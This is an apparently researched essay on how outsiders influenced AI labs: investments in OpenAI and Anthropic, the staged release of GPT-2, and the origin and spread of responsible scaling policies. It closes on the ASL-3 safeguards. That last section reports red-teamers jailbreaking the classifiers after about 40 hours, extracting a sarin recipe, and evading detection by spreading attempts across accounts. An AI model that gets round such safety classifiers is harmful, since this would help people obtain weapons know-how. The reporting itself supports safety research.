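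Tallinn thinks it plausible, though unclear, that having investors known for their concern about safety helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, declined a chance to invest in the company because he did not want to signal approval of its plans and feared that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about it. Tallinn has acknowledged that he also hesitated over signaling approval, and that he discussed the investment with Yudkowsky at the time.

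The grant may also have sped OpenAI up. One participant in the discussion of the board seat compared its research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. The chance of at least one breakthrough in n draws is:

1 − 0.99^n

On its own, $30 million would buy a 26% chance. For a lab that already had $100 million to spend, it would raise the chance from 63% to 73%. The commenter who wrote as a funder rejected the analogy, arguing that labs can raise money on a good story and modest progress. By this argument, OpenAI would have looked for investors sooner without the grant and might have set up its for-profit company before 2019, so the grant could even have slowed it down. But in late 2017, within a year of the grant, OpenAI's founders decided to create a for-profit company because they thought they needed billions, so $30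 million probably did not delay them much.

Investors, unlike donors, have the further problem that they grow richer as the lab grows. Tallinn's policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on making it safer, so his giving rises with the value of his shares. He argues that this is useful because his philanthropy is needed most if AI advances quickly. But shares in a private company are hard to sell, and he concedes that the policy works poorly if very advanced AI arrives before he can turn his shares into grants.

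The argument for funding a lab to gain a voice in it is strongest when the lab is small, its leaders are undecided and the funder's money is hard to replace. OpenAI in 2017 came fairly close to meeting these conditions. Anthropic was also small in 2021, but Tallinn has said its founders could have found the money elsewhere. He told Manifold in 2026 that he does not think he can make a company do something it does not want to do. By then he was putting more of his effort into building popular demand for regulation.

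## Advice and the staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to deceive others. In emails from 2016, its leaders had already expected to share less as their work advanced, and the Charter had since made this official policy. OpenAI first publicly applied this policy to GPT-2. Over the next nine months it released the model in four sizes, from smallest to largest, and studied the risks between releases. Outside researchers had recommended precautions of this kind a year earlier, in a report they wrote with OpenAI staff.

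### What OpenAI held back

GPT-2 can continue a text from a few opening sentences by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. It could also summarise a passage or answer questions about it without being trained for either task, though specialised systems did both better.

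The best-known sample began with two invented sentences about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued in the style of a news story, making up an evolutionary biologist, Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz, and giving the unicorns four horns. OpenAI had picked its samples by hand. In its announcement of the model, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI estimated that GPT-2 wrote reasonable text about half the time on topics common in its training data, and admitted that the model could do badly on technical topics.

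OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, post fake or abusive content on social media, and produce spam. The case therefore concerns misuse of a model that obeys its users, rather than loss of control. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model, but withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights (the values of its parameters). This was unusual because AI researchers normally put their code and trained models online so that others can check the results and build on them.

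OpenAI called the staged release an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. Shevlane's Oxford thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers and others in the field. It also found that OpenAI's staff were unsure how risky GPT-2 was, but expected later models to be more dangerous and wanted the field to have a procedure ready by then. The staged release was therefore partly practice for later models, which makes it harder to judge by the harm it prevented.

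### Four releases in nine months

At first, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. Shevlane notes that this looked like a partial release and that OpenAI did not call it a staged release until May. The documents therefore do not show that OpenAI had planned all four steps when it made the February decision.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the released model | What OpenAI reported at the time |
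|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Some other researchers could reproduce the full model |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model of this ability |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

OpenAI originally gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. In May it also began sharing the two largest versions privately with partners in AI and security research. It listed the considerations behind that month's release, including how easily people could produce coherent text with each size, whether others would soon publish something similar, signs of real misuse, demand for good uses, and the views of outside experts. It did not say how much weight it gave each one.

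By August four research organisations were studying the models. Cornell University tested how readily people believe generated text, and the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism looked at how extremists might use GPT-2. The University of Oregon tested the models for bias. The University of Texas at Austin examined whether software could still detect GPT-2's output after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of texts). OpenAI included their preliminary results in a technical report that month and updated it in November.

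In the first Cornell study, by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had generated the samples and chosen which ones to show, much as a propagandist would. The result is therefore a fair test of a person working with GPT-2, but it overstates how convincing the model's output would be without that selection.

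Cornell researchers later asked people to rate the credibility of text from three sizes of the model on a ten-point scale. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI said in November that the small final increase made it more inclined to release the full model. The weakness of this reasoning is that a lab that compares each version only with the previous one can take several small steps and end up publishing a model it would not have published in one. The larger measured increase, 0.65 points, came with the 774-million version, which OpenAI had already released in August.

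The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts from four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could write propaganda for each. This showed that extremists could use GPT-2 this way, but not that any were doing so or would gain much over writing the propaganda themselves.

Generated text was hard to detect reliably. OpenAI thought a working detector would probably have to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, and in November its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output. The gap matters because most text online was still written by people. If 100 of 10,000 articles are machine-written, a detector that catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 95 machine-written articles and 495 human-written ones. Only 16% of the flagged articles will be machine-written. At 99.9% accuracy on both kinds, about 91% would be.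 OpenAI concluded that detectors needed to be combined with human judgement and information about where a text came from.

It found no strong evidence that anyone had misused the released versions, although people had discussed using them for spam and phishing. It conceded that it could not know of every threat. The finding is also hard to interpret, because we would expect little misuse whether the staged release had given people time to prepare or GPT-2 had never been very dangerous.

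OpenAI chose its own partners, and a tester who depends on a lab for early access may hesitate to publish embarrassing results for fear of losing that access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access, partly to remove this fear.

### The Oxford workshop and the people who decided

The worry about misuse predated GPT-2. The earliest use of the phrase "malicious use of AI" that Shevlane found is in a 2016 Quora answer by the AI researcher Ian Goodfellow. Goodfellow thought that discussions of AI safety paid too much attention to machines having the wrong goals and too little to people using AI for bad purposes.

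In February 2017 researchers met in Oxford for a workshop on the subject, and a year later 26 authors published the resulting report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The lead author, Miles Brundage, then worked at Bostrom's institute, and his co-authors included Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI. The report urged AI researchers to take possible misuse into account in their work, to learn from fields such as computer security, and to consider assessing risks before publication and sharing some results only with selected organisations.

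OpenAI's treatment of GPT-2 followed this advice closely. It assessed the risks before publishing, cited computer security and biotechnology as fields with experience of such decisions, and gave the larger models to selected partners first. But Clark, Amodei and Brundage, who had moved to OpenAI by then, also helped to write the GPT-2 announcement. We would expect two texts with shared authors to resemble each other, whether or not the workshop had changed anybody's mind.

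Seven employees signed the announcement: those three, Amodei's sister Daniela, Sutskever, and the researchers Alec Radford and Jeffrey Wu. Brockman commented on drafts. Altman did not sign it and is not among the people thanked. Research and policy staff evidently took a large part in the decision, but the signatures do not show who approved it. Karnofsky, who sat on the board to oversee safety, is not mentioned either, so the announcement provides no evidence that his seat affected the decision.

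OpenAI thanked several outsiders for feedback on drafts of the announcement, including Allan Dafoe, who studied the governance of AI at Oxford, and the law scholars Rebecca Crootof and Ryan Calo. Dafoe and Crootof had also co-written the 2018 report. Their feedback does not show that OpenAI consulted them before deciding to withhold the model, since a company does not usually draft such an announcement until it is at least leaning towards the decision. Their comments might have changed how OpenAI justified the decision, or persuaded it to publish a small version of the model, but OpenAI did not say what they had suggested.

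OpenAI's leaders already accepted that some research should stay private, but they had said little about how to decide which results to withhold, or what to do with them afterwards. The workshop and the report described a specific danger to look for and suggested some practical measures, and OpenAI then hired Brundage, who had led the writing. Outsiders therefore most plausibly influenced the form of the decision, and did so more through collaboration and recruitment than by advising a reluctant executive. By February 2019 Brundage was an employee, so his part in the decision does not count as outside influence.

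Other motives probably played a part, though they explain less. Withholding the model brought OpenAI much attention, and OpenAI used the announcement to invite job applications. A desire for publicity could explain a dramatic announcement, but hardly months of work with outside partners. If OpenAI had wanted to keep GPT-2 for commercial reasons, it would not have given away the full model in November.

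### A student who changed his mind

Connor Leahy, a student, set out to replicate the full GPT-2 that spring. Google gave him free use of its hardware through a research programme. He wrote in his technical account, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, that he had trained the model for around a week on a machine more powerful than OpenAI's. He estimated that he had spent about 200 hours on the project and €600 to €800 of his own money on computing.

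On 6 June he announced that he would publish the model on 1 July. He gave several reasons, including that the release could help people learn to cope with misinformation online. He asked anyone who disagreed to try to convince him, and promised to read every reply. On 13 June he announced that he would not publish it. Both dates appear in the list of his posts that accompanies Leahy's *Counting Consciousness, Part 3* (2019).

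OpenAI contacted him almost immediately, and he talked for about an hour with Clark, Radford and Wu. He found them respectful, learned that OpenAI had debated the release internally much more than its announcement suggested, and heard from Clark about possible dangers of the model. By his own account, he was still not convinced that he should hold it back. Later that week he talked to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and that conversation led him to his new position.

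The argument that changed Leahy's mind was more about future AI systems than about GPT-2. According to this argument, somebody will eventually create a truly dangerous AI system, and researchers will need an accepted habit of caution before then. Such a habit cannot form if a lab that delays a release is ridiculed while someone else publishes the same thing and takes the credit, because everyone would then have a reason to hurry. Researchers should therefore respect one another's safety concerns even when a concern turns out to be mistaken. Leahy still believed most of what he had written about GPT-2 itself.

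This is a good argument for a student deciding whether to undermine someone else's precaution, but it has a drawback that grows with the size of the lab. If outsiders defer to every claim that a model is unsafe to publish, a company can use safety as an excuse to keep a valuable model to itself.

Leahy may instead have reversed his decision because his model turned out to be poor. With OpenAI's help, he found that he had made mistakes in evaluating it. His *Addendum* reports the model's perplexity on three standard tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower scores are better.

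| Test | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest version OpenAI had released. Some readers suspected that he would rather be remembered for restraint than for publishing a failure, and that attention from well-known researchers had flattered him. But Leahy disclosed the failure himself, and said that learning of it had at first made him more inclined to release the model, since it could do little harm. He also thought that somebody could use it as a shortcut to a better one. The respectful treatment may well have helped him listen, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's staff treated him just as well and did not change his mind.

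Leahy's reversal is stronger evidence of persuasion than anything OpenAI published about its own decision. He stated his plan, had the conversation, reversed the plan within days, and said which argument had persuaded him and that others had not. But his case is a weaker guide to how lab leaders behave because he had very little to lose. He had no investors, staff or competitors, and he had openly invited people to change his mind. Going public first also mattered, since Shlegeris later confirmed that he would not otherwise have talked to Leahy.

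OpenAI published the real model five months later, which ended the practical effect of his restraint. Leahy went on to found EleutherAI, which trained and published large language models of its own. The group began as a hobby project during the pandemic, according to the Open Source Initiative's *When hackers take on AI*. Leahy later became a prominent campaigner on the dangers of AI.

### Critics, copies and OpenAI's reply

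Many people in the field thought that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to get attention. The press reinforced that impression by reducing the decision to a slogan. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) still used it on the day OpenAI published the full model. OpenAI's own statements had been more tentative, but it chose to announce its doubts alongside its most striking samples, and could have foreseen that the samples would make the headlines.

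Researchers also objected that OpenAI was shutting out the people best able to study the risks. Shevlane reports that OpenAI prioritized limiting the model's spread over giving more researchers access when the two conflicted. Researchers outside the partner institutions who studied bias or built detectors had to work with a weaker model.

Even sympathetic critics wanted more people involved. The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), from the teaching and research group fast.ai, endorsed the Malicious Use report's call for a wider range of experts. It then made a case for releasing the model because that side had received little thoughtful attention. It did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released it.

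The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI and rejected the comparison with Photoshop, an older tool for making fakes that society had survived. It argued that fakes had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. This explains why easily produced text could be a new kind of problem. The benefit of withholding one model, if any, depended on how soon others could build it.

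Two master's students at Brown University replicated the full GPT-2 model within months and published their version before OpenAI released its own. In *OpenGPT-2* they stressed that they had no previous experience in language modelling, so many other people could do the same. They also argued that publication was useful for defence because large language models were the best available way to detect text from such models. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, concludes that a bad actor with enough skill and computing power could also have replicated GPT-2.

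OpenAI had never claimed that it could prevent this. It replied in February that withholding the model would at first reduce the number of organisations able to publish one, and give everyone else more time to discuss the consequences. In August OpenAI pointed out that nobody had yet published a full-size model, even though it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The AI company Hugging Face, and a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, had explicitly adopted similar staged releases. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, had published only a small version of its text generator.

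This is reasonable evidence that OpenAI's example influenced other developers, at least for a few months, but weaker evidence that the delay reduced harm. The Brown students published after that August update, and others released larger models before November. By then OpenAI's delay no longer kept anyone from getting the capability, and OpenAI said it had continued with its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. It also hoped that publishing the full model would help people detect the model's output, which was close to the Brown students' argument.

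According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), OpenAI gave outsiders access to GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, through an online service it controlled. The paper also reports that Stability AI tried to start with hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but the weights leaked after 12 days. By September 2026, labs were restricting who could use a model instead of starting with a smaller one. OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon with restricted initial access.

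## How an outside draft became company scaling policies

A company with a scaling policy states in advance what findings would make it stop and what safeguards it would need to continue. OpenAI had not specified such findings in advance when it released GPT-2 in stages. Christiano and METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea of scaling policies in 2023 and took it to the labs. Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta later published their own.

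### How a scaling policy works

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* says a good policy has five parts. The company states which abilities would make it unsafe to continue, which safeguards it needs, how it will test for early signs of danger, what it will do if it finds any, and how others can check whether it is keeping its word.

Anthropic (2023) built its first policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it based loosely on the American government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. It put its own model of the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2, meaning that the model showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a significant risk of catastrophe. For biological weapons, the rule for the next level works like this:

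1. Anthropic names the danger, which is that a model could help people to cause a catastrophe. By this it means something like thousands of deaths that would not have happened without the model.
2. It sets a capability threshold. A model reaches ASL-3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk, compared with what people can already learn from search engines and textbooks.
3. It tests its models for that ability, using tests that it develops with biosecurity experts.
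4. It requires two sets of safeguards. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic must have security good enough that terrorists and criminals are unlikely to steal it, and that governments could do so only at significant expense. Before releasing the model, it must have experts spend dozens of hours trying, and failing, to get seriously dangerous help from it.
5. It stops if the safeguards are missing. Anthropic pauses training and checks whether the test was a false alarm. If the model really is close to the threshold, training resumes only once the security is in place. If the model has already passed the threshold, Anthropic locks down access to it and its leaders consider deleting it.

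The tests in the third step measure what a model could do if it didn't refuse dangerous requests. Companies train their models to refuse them, but someone who stole a model could probably undo that training for less than 1% of what the model cost to train. Anthropic therefore counts refusals only when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

A company also has to detect danger before it arises, which is difficult because thorough tests take time and models keep improving during training. Anthropic measured progress in "effective compute", roughly the computing power needed to reach the same ability without better training methods. It promised to test after every fourfold increase and also every three months, and it aimed to make the tests trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger.

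Suppose that the tests trigger at an effective compute of C, so that the danger begins at 6C. In the worst case, a model passes a test just short of C. The next test comes just short of 4C, where the model fails, and the remaining margin is:

6C / 4C = 1.5

Training can continue within that margin while staff finish the tests. But if the tests are less sensitive than Anthropic hoped and the danger begins at 3C, the model becomes dangerous before anyone tests it again. Nobody could check the sixfold figure in 2023, because no ASL-3 model existed. METR conceded that the science of such tests was very new, and that it might not be possible to design tests that reliably catch early signs without constant false alarms.

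### The pitch to the labs

In February 2023 Karnofsky announced in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* that he would take about three months off, possibly longer, to work directly on AI safety. He planned first to help ARC and others write safety standards that were protective but practical enough for major labs to sign. He said some labs were already significantly interested in regulating themselves this way. That existing interest makes the advocates' success less surprising.

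By July he was advising METR. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he explained that METR was considering "proto-standards" that would tell a developer what to do if its model was dangerous in a particular way. One difficulty was deciding when a model had improved enough to need new tests, because better tools and training methods can make it more capable without making it bigger. Two months later, Anthropic dealt with this problem by using a measure of effective compute and tests every three months. This is only slight evidence of a connection, since anyone writing such a policy would have run into the same difficulty.

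In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky recalls pitching the idea with METR. This matches *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, where Christiano wrote in October 2023 that he had recently spent time refining the idea and advocating for it. The show notes to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* describe him as leading the push to get labs to develop such policies.

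Anthropic gave the same account. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, its chief executive, Amodei (2023), described responsible scaling policies as "initially suggested by the Alignment Research Center". In the policy, Anthropic wrote that it designed its commitments in the spirit of the framework that Christiano and METR were developing, and thanked METR for "substantial advice and collaboration". In its announcement, Anthropic also credited METR with originating the framework.

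Anthropic's statement that the idea came from METR is much stronger evidence than an ordinary thank-you, because Anthropic had an interest in appearing original and later advertised its policy as the first of its kind. It also had a motive to share the credit, since an outside research group's involvement made its self-imposed rules look more credible. But if it had only wanted that credibility, it could have thanked METR for its comments without crediting it with the idea.

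Anthropic took a framework from outside, a list of questions that every policy should answer, and its leaders worked out most of the answers. Amodei said that he wrote several drafts from scratch and spent 10–20% of his time on the policy for three months, while one of his co-founders spent half. The time they spent is evidence that they took the idea seriously, because a chief executive who only wanted to satisfy an adviser could have left the drafting to his staff.

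### What Anthropic kept and what it changed

Anthropic described METR's framework as still in development, so Anthropic's leaders probably worked from an earlier version than the one METR published a week later. METR may also have borrowed something from Anthropic. The following comparison of the two texts is therefore tentative.

| Part | METR's description | Anthropic's first policy |
|---|---|---|
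| Limits | Specific findings that would make it unsafe to continue | Numbered safety levels, with ASL-3 defined and ASL-4 left for later |
| Protections | The safeguards needed to contain catastrophic risks | Separate safeguards for training a model and for releasing it |
| Evaluation | Procedures for catching early warning signs promptly | Tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months |
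| Response | Readiness to pause until protections improve | A commitment to pause training or delay release, and to plan the company's finances for it |
| Accountability | Ways for key stakeholders to verify compliance and for third parties to criticise | Board approval of changes after consulting the trust, and a staff member in charge of compliance |

METR's influence is easiest to see in the part of Anthropic's policy about self-replication. METR studied whether a model could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new problems without human help. Anthropic made early signs of this ability the second way for a model to reach ASL-3, set the threshold at a 50% success rate on a list of tasks, and wrote that it had consulted Christiano and METR on the tests. The detailed tests came from that work with METR, although the general idea was no longer METR's alone, since several companies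 had promised the White House in July that they would test for self-replication. The two texts' shared concern with biological weapons is weaker evidence of METR's influence, because Anthropic had already tested its own models for that risk.

The numbered levels were Amodei's idea. They let Anthropic make firm promises about ASL-3 while leaving ASL-4 almost blank, provided it defined ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model. This made it possible to write the policy in 2023, but it postponed the hardest decisions, including what would count as safe for a model that might escape human control.

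Anthropic adopted less of what METR wanted on accountability. The board could change the policy after consulting the trust, as long as Anthropic published the change before it took effect. Christiano thought this was much better than nothing but would have preferred effective independent oversight. He also wanted outside audits of Anthropic's security, though he noted that nobody had yet worked out how to do them.

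The two texts also differ on what a careful company should do if others race ahead. METR would let the company continue if its rivals were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic allowed itself an exception only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. An ordinary competitor that pulled ahead would probably not have qualified. Anthropic's board could also rewrite the policy, so the narrower exception bound the company less than it seemed to.

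### Shared beliefs and personal ties

Anthropic's founders already knew, independently of METR, that AI could be dangerous, since Amodei had co-written the 2018 report on its malicious uses. The White House commitments of July 2023 already covered much of what Anthropic promised for ASL-2, and Anthropic named government proposals in Britain, the European Union and the United States as influences alongside METR. These facts explain Anthropic's willingness to adopt a safety policy better than they explain the policy's form and name.

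Karnofsky was promoting the idea to a company whose president, Daniela Amodei, was his wife. He disclosed the marriage in *We're Not Ready*, along with a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. One reader asked how much this had affected his preference for scaling policies over an immediate pause. The question is fair, since a pause would have cost Anthropic far more, but he also argued for a global pause in the same post.

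Anthropic announced the policy together with the appointment of Christiano, Dario Amodei's former colleague, as a trustee. The board had to consult the trust before changing the policy, so he would help oversee a rule based on his own framework. That role makes it hard to class him as an outsider on the day of adoption, though he had suggested the idea earlier, while heading a separate non-profit.

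These ties make it almost certain that Anthropic's leaders heard the argument from people they trusted, but friendship alone does not explain why the policy included a rule about self-replication tests. The ties also weaken the testimony, since everyone involved had personal reasons to speak well of the others, and they make it harder to tell where the idea began. METR credited Christiano with much of the intellectual content, and Karnofsky and its own Chris Painter with help on framing and language, but people who have talked about AI risk together for years may not remember who first said what.

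Anthropic would probably have published some safety rules around that time without METR, but probably not a policy with this structure. The case for outside influence is stronger here than for OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, because the decision-makers named the source of the idea and one of them described his own part in detail. This example is a poor guide to what other advocates can expect, because few of them have a close relative or former colleague running the company.

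### How the policies spread

METR hoped that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months. Karnofsky expected peer pressure to play a large part. He compared it with campaigns to get companies to treat farm animals better, in which the holdouts look callous once a few companies have agreed. Anthropic wanted imitators too. City AM's *Anthropic founder calls for a ‘race to the top’ in AI safety* reported that its co-founder Jared Kaplan hoped competitors would embrace similar policies. If other labs copied Anthropic, METR got what it wanted, but its influence on them was indirect.

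Governments were also encouraging such policies. Britain asked leading companies to set out their safety policies before its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and it promoted what it called "responsible capability scaling". In its reply, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the government's support, agreed that such a protocol was key to managing the risks, and wrote that "this motivated the publication" of its policy. "This" could refer to the government's support or to Anthropic's own belief in such protocols. If it refers to the government's support, Britain deserves some credit for the publication, which came six weeks before the summit.

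Britain's request was not entirely independent of METR. METR wrote that it had been consulting with several parties on these policies, and it linked to a speech by British technology secretary Michelle Donelan, a press release from a California state senator, and Anthropic's announcement as examples of their discussions. METR may therefore have reached some companies through the British government as well as directly, but this does not show who suggested the British wording.

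OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It would release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and would develop a model further only if that risk was "high" or lower. These are the same kind of conditional rule as Anthropic's, with risk ratings instead of safety levels. METR had access to OpenAI, having tested GPT-4 before its release, and both Christiano and Karnofsky knew the company well. In October Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft its policy, reported in *RSPs are pauses done right* that he had heard "positive signals from other labs". OpenAI could easily have heard the pitch, but this evidence doesn't show that the pitch influenced its decision. Anthropic's example and the British request explain the timing equally well.

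Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. The first version listed dangerous capabilities and possible levels of security but did not commit the company to a particular level for each capability. That same month, companies at a summit in Seoul voluntarily committed to publishing such policies. Imitation of other labs and government pressure are more likely causes of Google DeepMind's framework than METR's draft. The framework shares the draft's basic structure, but by then the company could have taken that structure from Anthropic or OpenAI.

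Anthropic later counted more than 16 companies that had committed to safety plans. *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)?* lists Microsoft, Meta and Amazon among those with frameworks from 2025. A public promise to governments is enough to explain these documents. In 2023, Karnofsky's interviewer had picked out Meta as the lab that would be hardest to bring in, given the views of LeCun, who led its AI research. Public commitments and the example of competitors seem to have influenced Meta even though safety advocates had little support there.

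### The dispute over a pause

In spring 2023, Anthropic and other labs declined to sign an open letter calling for an immediate pause. Under a scaling policy, they would pause only if tests found danger and safeguards were not ready. Some people who wanted development to stop at once feared that companies would use this weaker commitment to avoid an immediate pause.

Hubinger argued that the two demands were more alike than they seemed, because anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for ending it, and could campaign for companies to write that condition into their policies. He thought that companies would accept strict limits on future models more readily than a loss of present income. Governments could then make the rules compulsory, since acting against a reckless minority is easier once most of the industry has agreed to a standard. But companies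 may also break promises about future models more readily, as Google's promise of an ethics board for DeepMind suggests.

One commenter replied that the policies were vague on the most important point. Anthropic had not yet said what would make an ASL-4 model safe, so it was in effect asking the public to let it continue and trust it to find out. The commenter also objected to METR and Anthropic treating a moratorium as unrealistic, because the chance of getting one depends partly on what respected groups say about it. Another commenter disliked the name "responsible scaling policy" because it assumes that companies will go on building more capable models, just as a "responsible diving policy" assumes that people will dive.

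*On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* went further and argued that no lab had anything close to a real scaling policy, and that Anthropic had at best the beginnings of a policy for releasing models. This is overstated, since Anthropic had promised to pause training if its security was inadequate. But the criticism applies well to ASL-4 and above, where just creating a model might be dangerous and Anthropic had only early guesses.

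On 26 October 2023, METR revised its account of scaling policies because readers worried that it seemed to present them as a good substitute for regulation, or for an immediate pause that governments could enforce worldwide. The revised version states that METR does not intend the policies to replace regulation, and that its staff held different views about pausing.

Christiano and Karnofsky agreed with some of the criticism. Christiano thought a lasting, global and well-enforced pause, including a halt to some hardware production, would reduce the risk more than scaling policies could. But he doubted it was politically achievable, and thought a pause in the West alone might push development into countries with looser rules. He also conceded that "responsible" might be the wrong word for companies that still created a 1% risk of extinction.

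Christiano also made the more ambitious claim that a very good policy could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. In a reply to *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, one reader called this "wild" because the outcome depends so much on how difficult the problem is. If half of the risk comes from situations in which no company could develop adequate safeguards in time, for example, a policy that prevented every other disaster would only halve the total. Christiano could answer that a good policy would make companies stop in those situations, but the size of the reduction would then depend on whether they really stopped, and for how long.

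In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky estimated a 10% to 90% chance of misaligned AI running the world, or something similar, if developers built very advanced AI soon on roughly the current path. He wrote that there would be a global pause if everyone shared his views. He still worked on scaling policies because people who were less worried could also support them. He also feared that a badly designed pause, such as a weak executive order that the next president would probably overturn, might do more harm than good. This compromise offered much less to people who wanted to stop immediately.

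There is little evidence that scaling policies prevented a voluntary pause, because the labs had ignored calls for one before the first policy existed. The policies could more plausibly have weakened the campaign for a government-imposed pause by giving officials a milder measure to support. Britain's endorsement of responsible capability scaling is consistent with that concern, but Britain probably would not have backed a moratorium otherwise.

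The critics had better grounds for doubting how much the promise to pause meant. In October 2023 Karnofsky praised scaling policies as a chance to build wide agreement that pausing would be right under certain conditions. In 2026 he wrote that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal. The two statements are compatible if he mainly wanted that agreement to prepare the way for regulation. But Anthropic's commitment to pause, which it kept for 29 months, was printed in bold type, and people who read it in 2023 had good reason to think the company meant to stop on its own if it had to.

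## What the scaling policies changed, and how the commitment to pause was dropped

As far as outsiders know, Anthropic never paused under the scaling policy it adopted in 2023. The policy did change what the company worked on, and the best evidence is the ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic switched on in May 2025. In February 2026 it withdrew the policy's promise to pause. Karnofsky, who had pitched scaling policies before he joined Anthropic, led the rewrite.

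### The safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic designed ASL-3 mainly to keep novices from getting its models' help with dangerous weapons. Much of the work went into resisting jailbreaks, which trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. Anthropic runs separate AI models, called classifiers, that check users' requests and the replies of its chatbot, Claude, and block dangerous exchanges. It also vets users who need an exemption and pays outsiders to report weaknesses.

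Anthropic had published a plan for these safeguards seven months earlier, in October 2024, because its policy would require them once a model became capable enough. This timing is consistent with the policy having caused the work, but Anthropic might have done it anyway, since no company wants to be known for helping someone make a biological weapon.

Karnofsky rejects that rival explanation. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his post about the rewrite, he claims that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks for these particular dangers without something very much like the policy. Researchers gave priority to the classifiers largely because of the policy. But much of the difficulty was getting departments to cooperate. Engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless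 requests the classifiers had blocked, and make sure that partner companies offering Claude ran the same checks. Many of these people had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous.

According to Karnofsky, they were under pressure mainly because Anthropic had declared the goal publicly. Anyone who endangered it met resistance and could expect the matter to go to senior managers. The Responsible Scaling Officer was in charge of the policy and met regularly with the departments involved. Anthropic also published a report explaining why it believed the safeguards met its standard. When staff later wanted to loosen a classifier or grant an exemption, someone would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

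Karnofsky was well placed to see this, since he advised on the safeguards, reported to the officer and worked on the report. But he was also defending an idea he had helped develop, and his wife is Anthropic's president. His explanation of why the policy worked also supports the change he wanted, because if the pressure came from publicity and embarrassment, Anthropic could give up the threat of a pause without losing much. His account is more believable because he is unsure whether the jailbreak work deserved all the effort it got, and concedes that the researchers might have done something better with their time.

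Even if he is right, METR and Karnofsky deserve full credit only if Anthropic would not have written a similar policy without them.

A commenter who helps run LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, doubted that there was much success to explain. He believed that people could jailbreak practically any model with about ten hours' work, far less time than it takes to build a weapon. He cited a recipe for the nerve agent sarin that testers had extracted. Another commenter replied that the safeguards had not covered chemical weapons at the time. One of the testers confirmed this, but added that the team had later got past the biological filters too, after roughly 40 hours of work. The team reported that jailbreak, and it no longer works.

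Forty hours would not deter a determined group. But an attacker also has to avoid attention while trying one prompt after another. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of alerting Anthropic, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts does so is:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

The numbers are invented, and a careful attacker would spread the attempts over many accounts. An amateur would also struggle to tell a working recipe from a plausible but wrong one. The safeguards therefore probably make misuse harder but not impossible. The dispute is about how much protection they give, and it does little to weaken Karnofsky's claim that the policy made Anthropic try harder.

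### A mixed result on security

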